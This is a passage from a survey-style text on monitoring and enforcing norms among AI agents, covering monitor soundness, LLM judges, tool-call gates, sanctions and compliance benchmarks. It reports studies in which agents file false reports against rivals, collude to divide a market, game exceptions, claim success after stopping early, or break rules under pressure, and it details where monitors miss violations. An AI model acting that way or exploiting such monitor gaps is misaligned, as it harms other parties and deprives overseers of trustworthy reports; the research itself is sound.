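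A monitor is sound, meaning it never reports a violation that didn't happen, as long as $m(r)$ includes the true trace. A noisy camera may be unsound because it can rule out what really happened. A sound monitor may still leave some violations undecided, and it is complete only if it detects them all.

A norm is monitorable by a monitor if any two traces that look the same to the monitor either both violate the norm or both comply with it. The individual quota is not monitorable from the total catch, because a total of 35 tonnes could come from five catches of 7 tonnes or from four of 5 and one of 15, and only the second case violates the quota. A 50-tonne limit on the total is monitorable, although the total would not show who took too much.

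Several monitors that each miss some violations can sometimes detect all of them in combination. In an example from Bulling and colleagues, two cars approach a bottleneck from opposite ends. The car from the right has priority if both are waiting, and the two must never be in the bottleneck together. A monitor that checks only whether the left car gets through before the right one misses the case where they enter together and leave together. The designer could instead install three monitors that check the right car's position when the left car enters. One detects a right car that is still waiting, another detects one that is already inside and stays there, and the third detects one that enters at the same moment. Together they detect every violation, because there is no other way to break the norm.

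Each of these monitors in effect divides all traces into two groups. Bulling and colleagues prove that a single monitor is complete for a norm only if it separates the traces that violate the norm from those that comply, unless every trace complies or every trace violates it. A complicated norm therefore needs a complicated monitor or several simple ones, and $k$ monitors can divide traces into as many as $2^k$ groups. Checking whether a set of monitors is complete for a norm is PSPACE-complete, so it can be done with polynomial memory, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

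### Why obligations need deadlines

The duty to report catches needed a deadline because even a monitor with full observation sees only what has happened so far. Without a deadline, a trace in which B hasn't yet reported is always compatible with B reporting next season, however many seasons have passed. A monitor could therefore detect that the duty had been fulfilled, but never that it had been violated.

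A monitor can detect when an agent violates a prohibition that has no deadline, but it can't confirm compliance while the agent is still active. For some norms, it can never confirm either violation or compliance. For example, if an agent must eventually answer every request for a report, it may still answer a pending request, and after it answers one, another may arrive that it never answers.

A deadline solves the problem, and the monitor then needs very little memory. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, describe a procedure that steps through the trace and keeps one yes-or-no flag for each obligation:

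1. If the norm's condition holds, raise the flag.
2. If the flag is up and the deadline arrives without the required state, report a violation.
3. If the flag is up and the required state holds, lower the flag.

For the duty to report catches, the monitor sets the flag when B lands fish. If the flag is still set when the next season starts, B has violated the norm. The procedure works only if the monitor can check, at every step, whether the condition and the required state hold and whether the deadline has been reached.

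### Fitting the norm to the monitor

If a monitor can't check a norm, the designer can use a better monitor or settle for a norm that the existing monitor can check. Alechina and colleagues show how to find the best substitute. In their example, the speed limit on a road is 60 miles per hour and cars drive at 60, 70 or 80, but the camera can only detect whether a car is going faster than 70.

| Speed | Under the limit of 60 | What the camera registers | Under a limit of 70 |
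|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Complies | 70 or less | Complies |
| 70 | Violates | 70 or less | Complies |
| 80 | Violates | Above 70 | Violates |

The best substitute is a limit of 70. Anyone who exceeds 70 has also exceeded 60, so the camera never flags a driver who complied with the original norm, though it misses those who drive at 70. Alechina and colleagues prove that their substitutes are optimal, meaning that any other norm that the monitor can check and that never flags a compliant agent misses at least as many violations.

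Their construction gives the agent the benefit of the doubt on each part of the norm. With a prohibition, the monitor treats the condition and the forbidden state as true only if its observations guarantee them, but treats the deadline as past as soon as it might be. With an obligation, it treats the requirement as met whenever it might be. Their example is a university that requires lecturers to return proper feedback to students on time. A program can't easily judge whether feedback is proper, but it can check that the message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text. Lecturers who write proper feedback will pass this check, but so will those who paste the same paragraph into every message.

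Agents may learn which norm the monitor checks and follow it instead of the original, and that norm may not achieve the system-level goal. Suppose the scales at the lake can only detect whether a catch is above 12 tonnes. The effective quota is then 12 tonnes, and five agents who each take that much land 60 tonnes a season. A full lake drops to 80 tonnes, then to 40, and is empty in the third season. The designer therefore has to test the norm the monitor checks against the goal, even if the original norm would have been sufficient.

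### What errors do to the figures

The camera in this example can miss violations, but it never flags a compliant driver. Most real monitors also flag some compliant acts. Suppose agents perform 1,000 acts, of which 20 are violations, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of the violations but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other acts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 18 | 2 | 20 |
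| Compliant acts | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags, or 27 per cent, are correct. The monitor reports 93.3 per cent compliance, while the true figure is 98 per cent. An authority that fined the agent after every flag would punish 49 compliant acts along with the 18 violations.

The monitor looks much better if violations are common. If 200 of the 1,000 acts were violations, it would raise 220 flags, and 180 of them (82 per cent) would be correct. In general, if a share $v$ of acts are violations, and the monitor catches a share $c$ of these and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the share of flags that are correct is

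$$\frac{cv}{cv + f(1 - v)}.$$

The share of flags that are correct falls as the agents comply more often. If they all complied perfectly, every flag would be wrong, and the monitor would still report only 95 per cent compliance.

An operator who knows both error rates can correct the overall figure. The share of acts flagged is $F = cv + f(1 - v)$, so

$$v = \frac{F - f}{c - f} = \frac{0.067 - 0.05}{0.9 - 0.05} = 0.02.$$

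This recovers the true rate of violations but doesn't identify the 18 correct flags. It is also sensitive to small mistakes. An operator who believed the monitor wrongly flags 4 per cent of compliant acts, rather than 5, would estimate that 3.1 per cent of acts were violations.

### Language models as judges

When a norm exists only as a sentence in a prompt, the monitor is often another language model that reads the transcript. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* tested whether models can recognise violations of everyday norms, such as knocking before entering a room. Five models received 30 short stories, each as text and as a four-panel comic strip. They answered eight questions about each, including what the norm was, whether someone violated it and whether anyone scolded the violator.

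On average, the models answered 95.3 per cent of the questions correctly for the text and 83.6 per cent for the pictures. GPT-4o did best, with 98.75 and 92.5 per cent. They had the most trouble with stories in which someone punishes bystanders for failing to punish a violator, where median accuracy was 75 per cent.

Newer models have replaced all five, but the test was easy in some ways. Each story was about 100 words long and concerned one familiar norm, and 20 of the 30 stories contained a violation. Agents' transcripts can be much longer and contain far fewer violations.

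*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured how often judges miss faults in agents' traces and how often they raise false alarms. A scripted program correctly handled requests at a simulated customer-support desk. Mohammadi then made faulty versions of these runs by changing one thing in each, such as leaving out the eligibility check before a refund. This produced exact labels for 100 correct and 300 faulty runs without human judgement. The judges were two small, older models, so the exact figures may not carry over to current ones.

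One judge, running on Qwen2.5 14B, read only the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged 33 of the 100 correct runs. If 5 per cent of runs were faulty, only 9 per cent of its flags would be correct. Four of the six kinds of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge received the same text as for a correct run. It flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. In formal terms, these four kinds of fault were not monitorable from the reply. A test that used only faulty runs would have made the judge look partly successful at detecting them.

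The same model did far better when it saw every step and was told to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs. But 100 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 3.6 per cent. At that rate, if 5 per cent of runs were faulty, only 55 per cent of its flags would be correct.

This judge was also poor at checking the reply itself. In 50 of the faulty runs, the reply contained one of four invented promises. The judge flagged the promise of a voucher all eight times, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs. Real failures were also harder to catch. Mohammadi had a language model handle 60 requests in place of the script, and simple rule checks found 13 failures, of which the step-checking judge flagged six. In the other seven, the agent had stopped early and written a reply that sounded as if it had solved the problem.

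### Rules, wording and shared errors

The main argument for model judges is that they can consider context and apply norms that nobody has translated into logic. Mohammadi's test provides some evidence for this. In 50 runs, the program looked up the customer's order a second time when it should have read the refund policy. Eight hand-written rules missed all 50 because none required the policy step, but the step-checking judge caught them all. Mohammadi later wrote a rule that also caught them, but when a language model handled the requests, this rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the other checks had passed, while the judge flagged four.

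A program applies an exact rule more reliably than a model does. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of autonomous agents, gave a model judge the full transcripts and the source code of the program that graded the agents. The judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the program's fixed checks had caught, and sometimes excused the agent's behaviour. When it also had the server's complete logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. *Claw-Eval* therefore uses rules for whatever they can decide and models for the rest.

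Model judges are also sensitive to the wording of the question. When Mohammadi showed the judge every step but asked only about the reply, it flagged 138 of the 200 faults that left the reply unchanged. It had previously flagged all 200. The software that runs the model can also affect the results. After a software update, the judge that read only replies flagged 23 of the 100 correct runs instead of 33, though the model and the prompt were the same. An operator who had used the old error rate to correct compliance figures would have had to measure that rate again.

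A panel of judges might seem to solve these problems, but it helps only if the judges make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on a text-labelling task unrelated to norms. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The number of independent judges that a panel of $k$ is worth, if the average correlation is $\phi$, is

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k - 1)\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

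All nine judges were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one in the whole test. Asking one model several times also produces shared errors. Mohammadi took a majority vote over three answers from the step-checking judge, and the vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises. In 32 of those 42, none of the three answers flagged the run.

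*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) uses four models from different companies as judges and takes the median of their scores. It leaves out each model's verdicts on its own runs, in case models favour themselves. This doesn't protect against mistakes that all four share, and the possibility of shared mistakes also makes agreement between judges weak evidence of accuracy. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, the judge agreed with a more expensive model on 81 to 89 per cent of agents, and tended to report fewer violations. This comparison can't reveal kinds of violation that both models overlook.

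### Who does the monitoring

A central observer can compare all the agents' traces, but Dastani and colleagues note that it is a single point of failure and gathers sensitive information in one place. In an open system, there may be no one every party trusts with that information.

The agents can also monitor each other. They are already present and may see things that a central observer can't. But monitoring takes effort, and each agent would prefer the others to do it. An agent's goals can conflict with accurate monitoring, and some agents file false reports to get rid of competitors.

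An agent can also monitor itself, or its developer can build a monitor into it. For a language-model agent, the harness could check each action before carrying it out. An internal monitor can use information about the agent's state that outsiders lack, but the agent's owner controls the monitor, so the other parties have to trust the owner.

A monitor may be unable to check everything. Dastani and colleagues note that some norms take too many resources to verify even when all the relevant facts are observable, and that very large systems may have to accept detecting violations only with some probability. If the lake authority inspects each catch with a probability of 10 per cent, an agent that overfishes in all twelve seasons has a probability of $0.9^{12}$, or about 28 per cent, of never being inspected.

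In Bauer and Falcone's method, local monitors check a norm for the whole system by exchanging messages, usually fewer than they would have to send to a central collector. At the lake, A's monitor could subtract A's catch from the 50-tonne limit and send the remainder to B's monitor, which would subtract B's catch and pass the rest on. E's monitor would reach the verdict after four messages, whereas a central collector would need five. The drawback is that the verdict is delayed while the messages pass between monitors.

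### Violations that no single trace shows

Some violations can be detected only by combining observations of several agents. Suppose exactly one of agents A and B must stay ashore each season to keep watch. If A goes fishing, the pair complies if B stays ashore and violates the norm if B goes too. A monitor that observes only A or only B can never be used to determine whether the pair complied, but the two monitors combined always can. Bulling and colleagues use a norm with this structure as their simplest example of why monitors need to be combined.

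Other group norms concern long-term patterns, such as how unequally agents share a resource or whether they collude. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) defines norms over the state of the system and the actions of all the agents at once. A harmful pattern can persist even though no agent's program contains it. The paper's system monitors the agents' combined traces for statistical shifts. In simulations with up to 100 learning agents (not language models), some of them adversarial, the median time to detect a violation was 71 steps, and a quarter of detections took more than 177. Such a delay may be acceptable for an unfair allocation that someone can redo later, but not for a resource that can collapse before the monitor reacts.

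After a monitor detects a group violation, someone still has to identify the agents responsible. Alqithami divides the blame using a version of the Shapley value, the method Montes and Sierra used to divide credit among norms. In simulations where 10 per cent of the agents were adversarial, the agent assigned the most blame was actually responsible 97 per cent of the time.

However, the method can't distinguish between agents more finely than the norm does. Suppose the only norm at the lake is the 50-tonne limit, and the five agents take 10, 10, 10, 10 and 20 tonnes. Without any one of these catches, the total would be 50 tonnes or less, so the violation depends equally on all five agents and each receives a fifth of the blame. To single out the agent that took 20 tonnes, the designer needs an individual quota and a monitor that can measure individual catches.

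## How norms are enforced

Detecting violations affects agents' behavior only if violations have consequences. A designer can enforce a norm by blocking forbidden actions, which is called regimentation, or by penalizing agents after they violate it. Researchers have tried both on language-model agents.

### Locks and fines

Suppose the lake authority fits every boat with a lock that stops the winch once the catch reaches 10 tonnes. This works only if the scale works and no agent has another way to catch fish. The designer also has to foresee every good reason for a larger catch, such as a disease that is about to kill the fish anyway, because the lock can't allow exceptions that weren't built into it.

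A fine requires less foresight about agents' actions, because an inspector can weigh the catch when the boat returns and hear the reason for a large one. But the authority must find out which agent was responsible, and the fine must exceed what that agent gained, so the designer must estimate the gain. A fine also comes too late if the damage is irreversible, such as the collapse of the fish stock.

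The lock prevents violations, but it also leaves the designer with less information. If several agents regularly pay a fine to exceed the quota, the designer can see from the payments that the quota may be wrong. With a lock, the designer can see this only if the lock records failed attempts. The designer also can no longer tell from the catches how the agents would behave at a lake without locks.

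Sometimes the designer has no choice, as when a customer must pay for goods already delivered. Noriega and colleagues point out that in ordinary commerce each side relies on a third party, such as a government agency or a marketplace like eBay, to enforce the rules. People who find each other through classified advertisements on Craigslist are also subject to rules but have no ready means of enforcing them.

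### Checking actions before they run

A language-model agent acts mostly through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, for instance to cancel a booking. The software around the model can inspect each request before passing it on. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for writing such checks. Each rule has three main parts, as in this example for a household robot:

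| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The robot is about to pour a liquid |
| Check | The target is not on a list of things that may get wet |
| Enforcement | Stop the robot |

A rule can stop a robot from pouring water over a laptop while still letting it water a houseplant. Instead of stopping the agent, a rule can also make the model reconsider, carry out a substitute action, or ask the user for approval. Asking the user allows for exceptions that the rule's author didn't foresee.

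In simulated household tasks, the robot without rules carried out up to 79 per cent of the hazardous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With hand-written rules it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent. Checking the rules took under 3 milliseconds on average, while a typical run lasted several seconds.

Writing the rules was harder than running them. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules, one banned pouring altogether, so the robot could no longer water plants. For a coding agent, the rules the model wrote stopped 87 per cent of risky programs, but some of them protected only the files named in the examples and left similar files unprotected.

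Checks can also help an agent do its job. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied a simulated airline help desk whose tools carry out any well-formed request, including ones that the airline's policy forbids. In 78 per cent of the failures they observed, the booking records were left wrong without any error message. They added four gates, short programs that look up the booking and reject forbidden changes. Wrongly cancelling a booking spoils the task, but an agent blocked by a gate can still find the right answer. With the gates, the success rate of an agent running on GPT-4o-mini rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. In a smaller test, the newer GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent.

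Nearly all the gain came from one gate, which blocked cancellations that the policy didn't allow. All 161 of its rejections were correct. Another gate was right only 5 per cent of the time, so a designer has to test each gate separately. Such gates can enforce only rules that a program can check using the request and the current records.

Some rules depend on what happened earlier, such as a rule that the customer must confirm an exchange before the agent makes it. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) handle these with a policy written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They prove that their program allows a tool call only if the call satisfies the formal policy. If information is missing or a check fails to run, the program refuses the call, whereas Reddy and colleagues' system lets the call through when a gate crashes. Refusing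 is safer but may stop legitimate work. Other systems apply rules across several agents. For example, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) can block one agent's email because another agent read a secret file earlier.

In simulated customer service, agents without LeanGuard made at least 33 forbidden tool calls that changed the records, while agents with it made none. The proof covers only the formal policy, which leaves out parts of the plain-language policy. A model judge, which can make mistakes, still found breaches of the plain-language policy in 5.6 per cent of the guarded conversations, compared with 9.7 per cent of the unguarded ones.

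In another experiment, Sankar and colleagues tested a very strict policy that let agents read records but not change anything, then attacked the agents with malicious instructions. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. Many of those tasks required changes that the policy ruled out. The agents did as well as before on the telecom tasks, which required no changes.

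### When a sanction deters

A sanction has to make violating a norm worse for the agent than complying with it. Let $g$ be what an agent gains from a violation and $s$ what it loses from the sanction. Let $p$ be the probability that the authority sanctions a violator, and $q$ the probability that it mistakenly sanctions an agent that complied.

Compared with complying and going unpunished, a violator can expect $g - ps$. A compliant agent can expect $-qs$. Complying is therefore at least as good when

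$$-qs \ge g - ps, \quad \text{or} \quad (p - q)s \ge g.$$

Suppose an agent at the lake gains 10 tonnes by taking 20 tonnes instead of 10, and the fine is worth 40 tonnes. The authority catches half of all violators, so $p = 0.5$.

| Chance of a mistaken fine | Expected result of complying | Expected result of violating | $(p - q)s$ | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q = 0.05$ | −2 | −10 | 18 | Yes |
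| $q = 0.4$ | −16 | −10 | 4 | No |

The fine and the chance of catching a violator are the same in both rows. But in the second row, the agent is so likely to be fined even if it complies that it does better to take the extra fish. *Institutional AI* uses a similar condition but leaves out $q$, which amounts to assuming that the authority never punishes compliant agents. That version would give $0.5 \times 40 = 20$ in both rows and wrongly imply that the fine deters the agent in the second.

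A larger fine can make up for a small gap between $p$ and $q$. With $q = 0.4$, a fine of 100 tonnes would be just enough, but compliant agents would then lose an average of 40 tonnes each in fines. If the authority is as likely to punish compliant agents as violators, no fine can deter violations, because raising it makes complying and violating worse by the same amount.

The probabilities depend on the share of catches the authority checks as well as on the monitor's error rates. If the authority uses the monitor from the earlier example, with its rates of 90 and 5 per cent, on only a tenth of catches, $p$ is 0.09 and $q$ is 0.005. The fine then has to be worth about 118 tonnes to deter a gain of 10 tonnes.

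Removing an agent from the system is a weaker sanction near the end of a run. Suppose the authority bans violators from the lake, with $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.05$, and an agent expects to land 10 tonnes in each remaining season. With three seasons left after the current one, a ban would lose it 30 tonnes, and $0.45 \times 30 = 13.5$ exceeds the gain of 10. With two left, the figure falls to $0.45 \times 20 = 9$, which is less than the gain. An agent that knows the run lasts twelve seasons therefore has a reason to overfish from the tenth season on.

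An agent can also avoid sanctions by getting around a norm without breaking it. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this norm avoidance, giving the example of people who adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns because dog owners were allowed outside. A learning program can do the same. In one version of the game Pac-Man, the player must not eat ghosts, except for an orange ghost next to it, which it may eat in self-defence. Eating ghosts earns points, so a program that loses points only for violations has a reason to seek out orange ghosts.

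Alcaraz proposes holding an agent responsible for an exception if another available action would have made the exception less likely. The agent would then lose points for eating a ghost that it had deliberately approached, but not for eating one that had cornered it. This requires the learning program to estimate how each action affects the chance that an exception will apply, which is more than most monitors record. An agent can also have an innocent reason to trigger an exception, so the definition does not hold it responsible if that was the only way to reach another of its goals.

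### Agents that report one another

So far the chance of a mistaken sanction has been a fixed number. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt studied groups in which the agents themselves can raise it, by filing false reports. They built three simulated environments:

| Environment | What the agents do | What they compete for |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | Each writes posts to advertise a product | The votes of 64 simulated users |
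| Chatbots | Two agents answer the same request | The votes of five simulated users |
| Fishing | Each decides how much to take from a shared lake | Fish |

The norms came from Meta's advertising rules, OpenAI's policies and a United Nations code for fisheries. A run lasted up to 15 rounds, and in each round agents could report others for violations. An agent that the platform removed earned nothing for the rest of the run.

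Half the agents in each group were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of them by further training a language model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on bad advice and insecure code, which have nothing to do with advertising, chatbots or fishing. The good agents in those groups had similar training on good advice and secure code. In other groups, the bad agents had no extra training, only a prompt that set their character. The mildest prompt told them to win at all costs, a stronger one hinted at misusing reports, and the strongest told them to use reports as a weapon.

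At first, the platform removed every agent that anyone reported. The bad agents with extra training broke the norms more often than the good ones, although they had been instructed to follow them. On social media and among the chatbots, they also filed many false reports, and the platform removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the deterrence condition, $q$ had risen almost to $p$, so the threat of removal gave an agent hardly any reason to comply.

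At the lake, the same kind of bad agent reported mostly real violations. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that incentives explain the difference. An advertiser gains when any competitor is removed, honest or not, while a fisher gains most when those who overfish are removed. The agents' written reasoning partly supports this, since only bad agents mentioned using reports to get rid of competitors. The prompted bad agents were less selective. Even those told only to win at all costs filed so many false reports at the lake that most agents were gone within three rounds.

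A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved similarly after the same training. The number of competitors had no clear effect on the rate of false reports.

### Making false reports expensive

Ye and Steinhardt then compared five ways of handling reports. Four use a very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to check whether the reported agent's recent actions broke a norm.

| Mechanism | How the platform handles a report |
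|---|---|
| Naive | It removes the reported agent without a check |
| Checked | It removes the reported agent if the check confirms a violation |
| Backfire | It removes the reported agent if the check confirms a violation, and the reporter if not |
| RepVote | It weights reports by the reporter's reputation and checks an agent once enough weight has built up against it |
| EscRepVote | It works like RepVote but takes more reputation away for each further false report |

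In the last two mechanisms, an agent's reputation is

$$\rho = \frac{2 + v}{3 + v + \phi},$$

where $v$ is the number of its reports that the check confirmed and $\phi$ is a penalty for those it rejected. A new agent has a reputation of 2/3. When an agent files a report, the platform adds its reputation to a running total against the target, and runs the check when the total reaches 2/3. A new agent can therefore trigger a check by itself.

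The penalty for $f$ false reports depends on the update rule. The table's middle rule is a step in the argument for EscRepVote, not one of the five mechanisms.

| Update rule | Penalty $\phi$ | Reputation after 2 valid and 2 false reports | After 20 valid and 20 false | Valid reports needed to make up for 10 false ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight (RepVote) | $f$ | 4/7 = 0.57 | 0.51 | 20 |
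| Triple weight | $3f$ | 4/11 = 0.36 | 0.27 | 60 |
| Escalating weight (EscRepVote) | $3(1 + 2 + \dots + f)$ | 4/14 = 0.29 | 0.03 | 330 |

With equal weights, an agent can file one false report for every two valid ones and keep its original reputation indefinitely. Triple weights make this harder, but the reputation of an agent that mixes valid and false reports still levels off, at 0.25 if half of them are false. With escalating weights, that agent's reputation keeps falling towards zero. An agent with a reputation of 0.29 needs three reports to trigger a check on a target, while an agent with 0.03 needs about twenty.

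To compare the mechanisms, Ye and Steinhardt plotted the share of violators removed against the share of compliant agents removed as each run went on. They divided the area under this curve by the area random removals would give, so a score of 1 is no better than chance and higher scores are better. Each figure is an average over eight random seeds, and the best in each row is in bold.

| Environment | Bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
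|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Extra training | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| | Told to win | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| | Hint to misuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| | Told to misuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots | Extra training | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
| | Told to win | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
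| | Hint to misuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| | Told to misuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing | Extra training | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| | Told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
| | Hint to misuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| | Told to misuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Backfire does best where the bad agents file false reports constantly, because each false report is grounds for removing the agent that filed it. But it also removes good agents that make honest mistakes or whose correct reports the small model wrongly rejects. Among the chatbots with extra training, it did worse than random removal. EscRepVote never removes an agent for filing a false report. It came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and never scored below 1.77, which makes it the safer choice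 for a designer who doesn't know what kind of bad agents to expect. EscRepVote also needed less checking than Checked in 8 of the 12 settings.

Small differences in the table mean little. EscRepVote scored 2.76 there on social media against agents with extra training, but 3.40 in a separate test with four seeds instead of eight. That test also included penalty factors of 1, 5 and 7 in place of 3. A factor of 3 was best in six of nine settings, and a factor of 1 was never best.

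Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that their environments are simplified, that real agents don't divide neatly into good and bad, and that an adversary could try to fool the model that checks the reports. They varied only how the platform weighs evidence, and the only penalty was removal. In their formulas for reputation, they also assume that an agent files false reports at a steady rate, but a real agent could stop whenever its reputation ran low.

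The scores measure whether the platform removes the right agents, not whether the threat of removal makes agents behave better. An agent counts as a violator if it breaks a norm at any point in the run, so a bad agent removed before its first violation counts as compliant. The experiments therefore provide good evidence that agents will misuse a reporting system, but little evidence of how much a better one would deter violations.

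### Fines in a simulated market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used fines that build up gradually to try to stop language-model agents from dividing a market among themselves. The monitor needed no reports from the agents because everything they produced was public.

Two firms sell the same two products, A and B. The first firm can make A for 40 dollars a unit and B for 50, while the second can make A for 50 and B for 40. In every round, each firm decides how much of each product to make. The price of a product is 100 dollars minus half the number of units on the market, so it rises when the firms make less. Economists call this a Cournot market.

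If each firm responds as well as it can to the other, it makes 46.7 units of its cheaper product and 26.7 of its more expensive one, and earns 1,444 dollars a round. The study uses this equilibrium as its competitive benchmark. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its cheaper product and leaves the other product to its rival, each earns 1,800 dollars. Firms can arrive at such a division without agreeing on it, like the pricing algorithms that learned to avoid competition.

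Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes. The ungoverned firms had instructions to maximise profit and no rules. In the prompt-only regime, the firms' instructions also contained a written ban on coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production. In the institutional regime, a program examined the public figures every round and applied a fixed series of sanctions:

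- A warning cost the firm nothing.
- Fines started at 35 per cent of the round's profit and rose to 75 and then 100 per cent, with a minimum of 200 dollars.
- A suspension removed the firm from the market for several rounds.

Firms could regain good standing by changing their behaviour. Every round, each firm received a notice of its status and any penalties, with advice on how to recover.

These fines were large enough to meet the deterrence condition if the program imposed them reliably. Each firm earns an extra 356 dollars a round by fully dividing the market, while the lowest fine takes 630 of the 1,800 dollars it earns. If the program never fined a firm that competed, it would have to fine a firm that divided the market in at least 56 per cent of rounds to deter division.

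The study used three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) in same-model and mixed pairs, with 90 runs per regime. It sorted the runs into tiers from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion).

| | Ungoverned | Prompt-only ban | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit in dollars | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

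The written ban made no reliable difference to the average tier. Two GPT-5 Mini firms reached a higher average tier with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). The institution lowered the average tier for all six combinations of models by intervening often. Across the 90 runs, it issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, but only 12 suspensions.

### What the collusion tier measures

The tier depends on concentration and specialisation. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product, and it ranges from 0.5 for an equal split to 1 for a monopoly. Specialisation is how unevenly a firm divides its output between the products. The study compares both with their equilibrium values.

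These two quantities are also among the four signals that trigger sanctions. The other two detect firms that change their output in step or keep producing very similar quantities. Firms then received notices with the instruction to "diversify across commodities", which directly lowers specialisation and, when both firms do it, concentration. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also chose the fines and other settings by testing which ones reduced severe tiers. They collected new runs for the final comparison, so the improvement isn't just the result of picking settings that happened to do well, but they used the same measure on the new runs.

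The experiment therefore shows that firms reduce what the institution fines them for. The drop in profit doesn't show whether buyers benefited, because fines lower profits even if prices stay the same. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices. Firms under the written ban received neither, so regular feedback and advice may have produced part of the effect.

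The study's formulas show how far the tier can depart from buyers' interests. Each row of this table covers the case where both firms follow the same pattern.

| Units of cheaper and dearer product per firm | Price of each product | Profit per firm | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7 and 26.7 (equilibrium) | 63.3 | 1,444 | 0 |
| 60 and 0 (full division) | 70.0 | 1,800 | 4 |
| 30 and 30 | 70.0 | 1,500 | 0 |
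| 80 and 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 | 4 |

Two firms that each make 30 units of both products charge buyers as much as under full division, and still earn more than in equilibrium. Their tier is 0 because neither specialises. The signal for very similar quantities might lead to a fine, but the outcome measure would count the run as free of collusion.

The last row is close to the results of an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, which this one was meant to replicate. Firms in that study often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. This counts as severe collusion under the tier system, even though the firms produce so much that buyers pay less than in equilibrium. An institution that moved the firms to the equilibrium would lower the tier from 4 to 0 and raise both prices by almost 6 dollars.

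## Tests of whether AI agents follow norms

Suppose a sixth agent starts fishing at the lake. The authority can write the quota of 10 tonnes into the agent's instructions, which the agent then has to obey. Other norms, such as not taking fish from another boat, may go unmentioned because any newcomer should know them, and the agent has to notice when they apply. The lake may also have customs that no newcomer could guess, such as launching boats only from the left jetty, and the agent has to work these out from how the others behave. Researchers have built tests for each of these abilities, and the same model can do well at one and badly at another.

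### Written rules under pressure

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, introduce MAC-Bench, which tests whether agents keep to laws and security standards while someone pushes them to cut corners. Language models do most of the work of building the test:

1. One model turns legal and technical texts into rules that a program can check. The texts include the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), China's personal information law and lists of common security flaws. This step produced 847 rules.
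2. Another writes scenarios in which a rule gets in the way of a task. There are 4,128 of them.
3. Another builds a simulated workplace for each scenario, with databases, files and online services that log everything the agents do.
4. An auditor, either a program or a language model, checks the whole log against the rules.

The agents' instructions contain a "Compliance Charter" with general obligations, such as following GDPR principles. The scenarios apply up to four kinds of pressure. Zhao and colleagues tested six models with each kind separately, and this table shows the compliance rates of three of them, in per cent.

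| | No pressure | Authority | Urgency | Sympathy | Vague wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 40.2 | 62.5 | 71.4 | 48.3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 99.2 | 78.5 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 84.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.3 | 30.1 | 45.8 | 52.1 | 38.9 |
| Average fall, all six models | – | 48.8 | 34.7 | 28.8 | 38.4 |

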